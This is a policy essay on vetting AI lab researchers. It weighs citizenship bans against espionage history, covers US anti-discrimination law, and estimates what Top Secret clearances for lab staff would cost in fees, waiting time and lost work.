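Aldrich Ames, Robert Hanssen, Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira were all born in the United States, as opponents of a ban often point out. Their cases show that American birth doesn't guarantee loyalty, but not that foreign nationals are equally safe. All four held clearances, which non-citizens can't get, so no foreign national could have been in their position.

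Amy Kremer chairs Humans First, which calls foreign staff a security risk. According to Mint, she told Fox News Digital that "you don't have to steal an entire AI model" to learn what a company is working on and with whom. She is right, but an American employee could reveal the same things.

### The China Initiative

The Justice Department has already tried looking for spies among scientists with ties to China. It launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and won some serious cases. Xu Yanjun, the Chinese intelligence officer who directed Ji, was sentenced to 20 years in prison for trying to steal aircraft engine technology.

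Prosecutors also charged some academics with hiding their Chinese jobs or funding from universities and grant agencies, often without accusing them of passing on secrets. MIT Technology Review examined 77 cases in 2021 and found that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of all defendants had been convicted by then.

Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, lost his job after the FBI accused him of concealing links to a Chinese university. At his trial, an agent admitted using false information to put Hu on the no-fly list. The jury could not agree, and a judge acquitted him in September 2021. Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, was arrested in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped the case a year later. The Justice Department ended the China Initiative, the programme behind both prosecutions, in February 2022. Matthew Olsen,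 the official who closed it, said he had found no racial bias in the decisions to prosecute, but accepted that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias.

These cases matter for a lab because it would look for the same kinds of ties. American universities spent years encouraging their professors to collaborate with China, so an honest researcher may have an old visiting post or joint grant that she has half forgotten. If she leaves it off a form, an investigator could mistake the omission for deceit. A lab would learn more if it let people correct their forms without penalty and suspected only those who hid a tie when asked about it directly.

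### Would researchers leave?

The initiative frightened people. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 faculty members of Chinese descent in the United States and reported in 2023 that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country.

Far fewer seem to have left, at least among the strongest AI researchers. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that 87 of 100 top Chinese AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 still did. They had stayed through the China Initiative and several years of worsening US-China relations, which suggests that moderate vetting would not drive most of them away. But nobody had barred them from their field, so we can't infer from this what they would do if the government kept them off frontier models.

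Researchers who did want to leave would have places to go. Just Security describes China as the main alternative and notes that Beijing recruits top scientists, including some with no ties to China, through programmes such as Qiming. Allied countries are also trying to build their own frontier models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that a group of British companies, including the defence manufacturer BAE Systems, plans to design one, and argues that the June letter will strengthen such efforts.

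Losing even one person can do serious harm. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and worked on American missiles during the Second World War. The government revoked his clearance in 1950 because it suspected him of communism. It then kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date, before letting him go to China in 1955, where he led the development of the country's ballistic missiles. Historians still argue about whether he had been a communist, but he might have stayed in the United States instead of working for a rival if the government had treated him differently.

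### The émigrés at Los Alamos

The wartime atomic project is a useful test case because it depended on foreign-born scientists and was also infiltrated by spies. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he ran the first nuclear reactor in December 1942, a year after Italy and the United States went to war. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, was German-born and became a US citizen in 1941. Leo Szilard, Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner all came from Hungary.

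Early vetting of these scientists went badly. In 1940, Army investigators reported that Fermi was "undoubtedly a Fascist" and that Szilard was very pro-German. In fact, Fermi had left Italy because its racial laws threatened his Jewish wife, and Szilard was a Jewish refugee who had spent the previous year warning that Germany might build a bomb. The investigators advised against employing either man on secret work, but the government hired both.

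Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union the plutonium bomb's design, was a German communist who fled to Britain in 1933. The British security service received a report of his politics the next year. Britain interned him in 1940, released him, put him on its atomic project in 1941 and made him a citizen in 1942. When he came to the United States with the British mission, American officials accepted Britain's assurance that he was reliable and did not investigate him themselves. Nobody caught him until decoded Soviet messages pointed to him in 1949.

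A rule against foreign-born scientists would have kept Fuchs out of Los Alamos, along with Bethe, Fermi and Teller. It would have missed the three other known spies there, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer, who were all born in New York. It would also have missed George Koval, who was born in Iowa and worked on the Manhattan Project at Oak Ridge and in Ohio. Koval had moved to the Soviet Union with his parents, and Soviet military intelligence trained him there before sending him back. Checking only his citizenship would not have revealed his eight years in the Soviet Union, the period that most needed checking.

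The comparison with AI labs has limits. Most of the émigrés had fled the government that the project was meant to defeat, and the spies were working for an ally. Few researchers from China are refugees, and many still have close family there. But the project suggests that officials should have focused more on what Fuchs and Koval had done abroad and less on where people were born. It also shows the risk of relying on a foreign government's vetting without seeing the reasons behind it.

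### What an employer may do

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. The Supreme Court held in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973) that this ban does not cover citizenship requirements unless they have the purpose or effect of discriminating by national origin. A lab that accepted British citizens but turned away Chinese citizens would probably be discriminating by national origin.

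The Immigration and Nationality Act generally forbids citizens-only hiring and protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents. Permanent residents can lose this protection if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. The Act doesn't protect people on temporary visas, but several courts have read an 1866 civil rights law as protecting them from private employers that discriminate against non-citizens.

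Both statutes make an exception for genuine legal requirements. If an executive order or a government contract limits a job to citizens, the lab can follow it. A lab can also keep a visa holder off controlled work until the government grants a licence. But it can't hire only Americans to avoid the trouble of complying with export law. In 2023 the Justice Department accused SpaceX of using export rules as an excuse to reject refugees and people with asylum. SpaceX denied it, and the department dropped the case in 2025. General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle claims that it had combined its export checks with checks on the right to work and demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents.

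A lab that vets foreign ties would be safer if it asked everyone in the same job the same questions. An American-born engineer who consults for a company in Shenzhen would then have to disclose that work, just as a colleague from Shenzhen would. If the lab reviewed only people with Chinese names or passports, it would risk lawsuits and miss the American consultant.

### A life in two countries

A lab could also base eligibility on how much of a person's recent life it can check, rather than on nationality. Britain takes a similar approach, normally expecting about five years' residence in the country for its Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting, its more thorough level. Departments decide separately whether a job also requires British nationality.

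Suppose a researcher came from Wuhan to Pittsburgh for her doctorate at 23 and is now 34. Investigators can check all eleven years of her American addresses, tax returns, supervisors and flatmates. An American colleague of the same age has spent six of the last ten years at a laboratory in Beijing. A citizenship rule would admit him and exclude her, although investigators could learn much more about her recent life than about his.

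Such a rule would not catch an agent a foreign service had prepared before she left home, and it would not protect a researcher's parents. It could also put recent immigrants at a disadvantage, so a lab might have to defend it as necessary for the job. It would work best alongside limits on access. A newcomer from any country could start on less sensitive projects, then move to more sensitive ones as she builds up more years that investigators can check.

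## What vetting thousands of researchers would cost in time, money and staff

A private company that seeks a Top Secret clearance for an employee now waits about eight months on average. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) divides the wait into three stages, according to figures reported by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances.

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
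|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

Adjudicators now take longer than investigators at both levels. If DCSA doubled its investigators and changed nothing else, most of the wait would remain.

Other official figures are lower, partly because they leave out the slowest cases. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) says the fastest 90% of applicants for high-risk jobs, which include those that need Top Secret clearance, waited 148 days in early 2026. That was down from 205 days the previous quarter, but still almost twice the 75-day target. These figures cover the whole government, while the 243-day figure is an average of all cases at private companies.

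The missing 10% matter to an AI lab because applicants with relatives abroad and years of foreign travel are more likely to be slow cases. ClearanceJobs (2026) warned in March that many people wait six months to a year, or longer for Top Secret, once polygraph backlogs and complicated cases are included. The official figures are also somewhat unreliable. According to *DCSA Processing Times*, a guide for employers, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) sampled 42 of the government's statistics on waiting times and found 36 inaccurate.

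The queue has also been growing. The Performance Accountability Council's main report counts 121,000 pending DCSA investigations in spring 2026, while its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) counts more than 152,000, up from 98,000 in January. The council attributes the rise partly to continuous vetting, because investigators have to follow up the more serious alerts. Those cases rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter, so monitoring people who already have clearances can delay those waiting for one.

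### Prices and headcounts

The investigation itself is fairly cheap. DCSA (2025) charges the Pentagon $6,240 for a standard Top Secret investigation and decision in the fiscal year that began in October 2026, and $735 for a Secret one. Checks abroad add $990. DCSA stopped offering most routine reinvestigations in June 2026, so the main later expense is continuous vetting, which costs $94.80 a year. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) points out that the government pays these fees even when the applicant works for a contractor.

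OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Fortune (2026). Palazzolo (2026) put Anthropic's staff at around 3,000 in May. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing implies at least 5,000, since the company took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and $6.6 million per employee over the last twelve months, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Epoch AI, a research group, cautions that reported headcounts at both companies are hard to verify and may be months old.

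### A lab of 5,000 people

Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees and the government requires Top Secret clearances for all of them, for 500 or for 50. The estimate below rests on these assumptions:

- 30% of the staff in each group are not US citizens, and none of them can get a clearance;
- the government pays DCSA's standard price for each citizen, and half of them need checks abroad;
- each case takes 243 days, however many the lab submits at once;
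- people who are waiting do other work, but get a fifth less done;
- each person's work is worth $500,000 a year;
- 5% of the citizens withdraw or fail.

Only the prices and the 243 days come from official figures. The rest are guesses that a reader can replace.

| | Everyone | 500 people | 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-citizens who cannot get a clearance | 1,500 | 150 | 15 |
| Citizens who apply | 3,500 | 350 | 35 |
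| Investigations and decisions | $23.6 million | $2.4 million | $240,000 |
| Continuous vetting, per year | $332,000 | $33,000 | $3,300 |
| Total time spent waiting | 2,330 person-years | 233 person-years | 23 person-years |
| Value of work lost | $233 million | $23 million | $2.3 million |
| Citizens who withdraw or fail | 175 | about 18 | about 2 |

On these assumptions, the waiting costs about ten times as much as the investigations. Even if waiting made people only 2% less productive, the lost work would roughly equal the fees. The one-fifth loss is probably too low for the first column, because a lab where every job needs a clearance has no other work to give people while they wait. If those people did nothing for eight months, the lab would lose work worth nearly $1.2 billion.

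The lab could avoid much of this by letting current staff keep working while DCSA investigated them, but it would then have to trust people the government had not yet checked. This would not solve the citizenship problem either. Each ten-percentage-point rise in the share of non-citizens adds 500 people in the first column and five in the last. A lab could probably find other jobs for 15 people who lost access to the weights, but 1,500 people would be nearly a third of the company.

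The 5% is the least certain number. In reports that the Director of National Intelligence sent to Congress in the 2010s, most intelligence agencies refused clearances in fewer than 10% of decisions. But those percentages leave out people who gave up or never applied. The council acknowledges that many qualified candidates have passed up government jobs to avoid the vetting, but it doesn't estimate how many.

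### Eight months at an AI lab

Most people at the leading labs arrived recently. OpenAI had 770 employees in late 2023 and Anthropic had 300, according to The Information. Even if none of those employees had left, 83% of OpenAI's staff in March 2026 and 90% of Anthropic's in May would have joined since. A clearance rule in force throughout that period would have delayed most of the two companies' employees at some point.

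Many staff also leave within two years. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's hires and 67% of OpenAI's were still at the company after two years. If OpenAI had required a Top Secret clearance, someone who left after two years would have spent a third of that time waiting for it.

Staff turnover makes the expense recur. If the lab of 5,000 stopped growing but replaced a fifth of its staff every year, it would hire 1,000 people a year, of whom 700 would be citizens and need investigating. About 470 people would be waiting for a clearance at any time, compared with about five if only 50 jobs needed one.

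AI also advances quickly compared with the clearance process. An engineer who applied on the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, and waited 243 days would have heard back in January 2026, after Anthropic had released Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. Better algorithms have historically taken about as long, eight months, to halve a language model's computing needs. The project a researcher was hired to join could easily be over before she was cleared to work on it.

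A defence contractor has the same problem, but it often knows years ahead which aircraft or satellite it will work on. A lab that has just found a promising training method wants to move people onto it the following week. To do that, it would have to keep a reserve of cleared staff, which makes it harder to keep the cleared group small.

### Who would fail, and who would not apply

Drug use is probably the most common problem for American applicants from Silicon Valley. The SF-86 asks about illegal drug use over the past seven years, and federal law bars agencies from clearing anyone who currently uses illegal drugs. Recreational marijuana is legal in California but still illegal under federal law. Past use does not automatically disqualify someone, but the experts the Institute for Law & AI consulted said that some agencies tolerate almost none, while others disregard use from several years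 ago. Some agencies grant waivers for people they badly need, without any consistent standard. A researcher can't easily predict the result, so she may decide not to apply.

Foreign relatives are a bigger problem at an AI lab than at most employers, because so many researchers have studied or worked abroad. An American who married a Chinese classmate can apply but should expect more questions and a longer wait. Once cleared, she would also have to report trips to see her in-laws.

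A clearance also limits what people can publish, sometimes for life. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book in 1977 without submitting it for the review he had agreed to. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take all his profits from the book, even though the government had not claimed in court that it contained secrets. A machine-learning researcher who later moved to a university might have to submit papers related to her old work and wait for an official to read them. Researchers build their reputations on publications, so these limits would hurt their careers more than those of most engineers.

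Some people would also find the workplace unpleasant. Staff in a secured room must leave their phones outside, cannot work from home and can use only the software on its closed network. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep an open research culture, partly because it attracts staff and partly because they think it leads to breakthroughs. A lab that moved its researchers into secured rooms would give up the open culture it has used to recruit them.

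### What surveys and other fields suggest

Surveys show that AI researchers are less hostile to military work than the industry's reputation suggests. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed about 160 American AI professionals and reported in 2020 that most felt positive or neutral about projects funded by the Defense Department. In a survey of 524 machine-learning researchers, published in 2021, Baobao Zhang and colleagues found that most opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons but far fewer objected to military logistics. Most also thought institutions should review research for possible harms before publishing it.

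Both surveys are several years old and covered kinds of work rather than clearances. A researcher who would happily improve the Pentagon's logistics may not want an investigator questioning her neighbours about her. Another who supports a review for harmful research may object if the reviewer works for an intelligence agency.

More people also say they will leave than actually leave. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, but only about a dozen reportedly resigned over it. Google then announced it would not renew the contract, so nobody knows how many would have left if it had.

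In 2007, 28 scientists and engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds spacecraft for NASA, sued over new background checks. The checks asked about drug treatment, among other things, but were much milder than a Top Secret investigation. The staff who sued were employed by a contractor and, like most AI researchers, worked on unclassified projects. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 2011. They were a tiny fraction of a workforce of several thousand, but a group that small can still include people who are hard to replace.

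The best comparison for AI may be research on dangerous pathogens. After someone mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress required the FBI to check everyone with access to certain pathogens. Congress also barred some people from access, including users of illegal drugs and many citizens of countries that the United States considers sponsors of terrorism. In a 2010 study, Beatrice Dias and colleagues compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the rules.

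They found that the field grew, with more people publishing on both pathogens and more newcomers arriving. But researchers also came and went faster than before, which did not happen among scientists studying a bacterium the rules didn't cover. Government funding per published paper rose two- to fivefold. The government was spending heavily on biodefence at the time, which probably explains both the newcomers and some of the extra cost per paper. Still, strict vetting evidently did not empty the field while it was well funded. AI labs are well funded too, but an anthrax researcher couldn't escape the rules by moving to a competing American laboratory.

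### Ways to shorten the wait

The government already lets most people start work before it has finished checking them. Agencies look at the person's form, fingerprints and the most useful records, then make a preliminary decision. This process took an average of 24 days for high-risk jobs in spring 2026, according to the council. It estimates that about 80% of people going through vetting don't have to wait for the final decision, though only about half of agencies sent data.

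Interim clearances work in a similar way and can save several months. But the Institute for Law & AI reports that some agencies rarely use them, and others restrict interim holders so much that they can do little useful work. The restrictions limit what someone can learn before being fully vetted. At a lab, a researcher admitted after 24 days could have more than seven months of access before the full investigation and decision were complete. An agent carefully prepared by a foreign service would probably pass a quick records check and then have ample time to learn a training method.

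Temporary access can also outlast its purpose. In January 2025 President Trump authorised interim access to Top Secret material for new White House staff, for up to six months. One of his aides worked there for more than a year without completing the normal clearance process, and declined several times to begin it, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*. She has since received a clearance, and it is unclear whether she was one of the people with interim access. A lab facing a deadline would be tempted to make the same kind of exception for a star researcher. It could prevent this by making interim access expire automatically.

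DCSA also sells a priority service, which costs the Pentagon $499 more for a Top Secret case. This might help a lab with 50 applicants, but it moves them ahead of other people without adding staff at the agency. If officials gave priority to all 3,500 applicants from one lab, a nuclear engineer or a Navy technician might wait longer, and the lab's applicants would mostly be waiting behind one another.

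Another option is to accept a clearance the person already has. Transferring one within the Pentagon takes two days or less, but transfers between agencies can take weeks or months because agencies interpret the standards differently. Faster transfers would suit AI researchers, who often move between labs, but a new employer would also inherit any gaps in the previous employer's records, as the NSA did with Edward Snowden. A researcher who leaves cleared work for more than two years, for example to work at a university or start-up, normally has to apply again.

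AI may speed up parts of the process. In June, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quoted a DCSA official who described using AI to make "little tiny decisions" and then pass them to a human. The "months to hours" claim can't apply to whole cases yet, because the average high-risk investigation still took 82 days that quarter. A separate system, eVetting, decides simpler cases automatically, but the case of a researcher with a foreign spouse, ten years of conference travel and some past marijuana use is unlikely to be among them.

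A lab could also save a little time, without any security risk, by helping staff fill in their forms properly. In spring 2026, DCSA rejected 2.9% of cases at the start of the process, mostly for problems such as missing fingerprints, and each rejection added an average of 12.5 days.

### What money cannot buy

Companies this rich can afford the fees. The $23.6 million for vetting everyone is less than four times Anthropic's annual revenue per employee, which is $6.6 million. Even the $233 million of lost work would not ruin a company that took in $33 billion in nine months. The dollar cost alone is a weak argument against clearances.

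But a lab can't hire its own adjudicators, because only the government can grant a clearance. DCSA makes 85% of federal security clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025), so there are few other places to apply. Congress could let labs pay for more DCSA staff, but new investigators and adjudicators would need training before they could handle difficult cases. The government has also struggled to improve the process with the money it already had. It planned to finish a new computer system for background checks in 2019 and now expects to finish in 2027 or 2028, according to a GAO official's testimony to a House hearing, summarised in EIN Presswire's *Hearing Wrap Up*.

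One lab's 3,500 applicants would add about 2% or 3% to the pending investigations, which would not overwhelm the system. Five such labs would add between 12% and 14%, and probably more to the workload, since Top Secret cases need far more interviews than most. Many of those interviews would be in and around San Francisco, so investigators there would be especially busy. If each of the five labs sent only the 50 staff in its most sensitive roles, DCSA would receive 175 applications, which would barely affect its workload.

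Extra staff at DCSA would help with continuous vetting alerts only if some of them worked on those too. Companies complained to the agency in 2026 that they couldn't reliably predict when it would resolve an open alert, according to ClearanceJobs. Someone with an open alert can often keep working, but may be unable to move to a new project until the agency resolves it. An AI researcher who changes projects every few months could face this delay repeatedly.

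Higher pay would persuade some researchers to accept the intrusion. It would be less persuasive to people who already have millions in company stock, and it would not make those the law excludes eligible. Unlike the weapons scientists, AI researchers who dislike the rules at one lab can take a similar job at another within weeks.

A lab that required clearances on its own would take most of the risk, because competitors with weaker vetting could hire the people who had failed, the people who were tired of waiting and the non-citizens, all of whom would bring what they knew. A rule for every American frontier lab would remove this problem among those labs, but it would have to define a frontier lab. If the definition depended on the size of a company's models, researchers could leave to found a company with smaller models and work outside the rules until those models grew.
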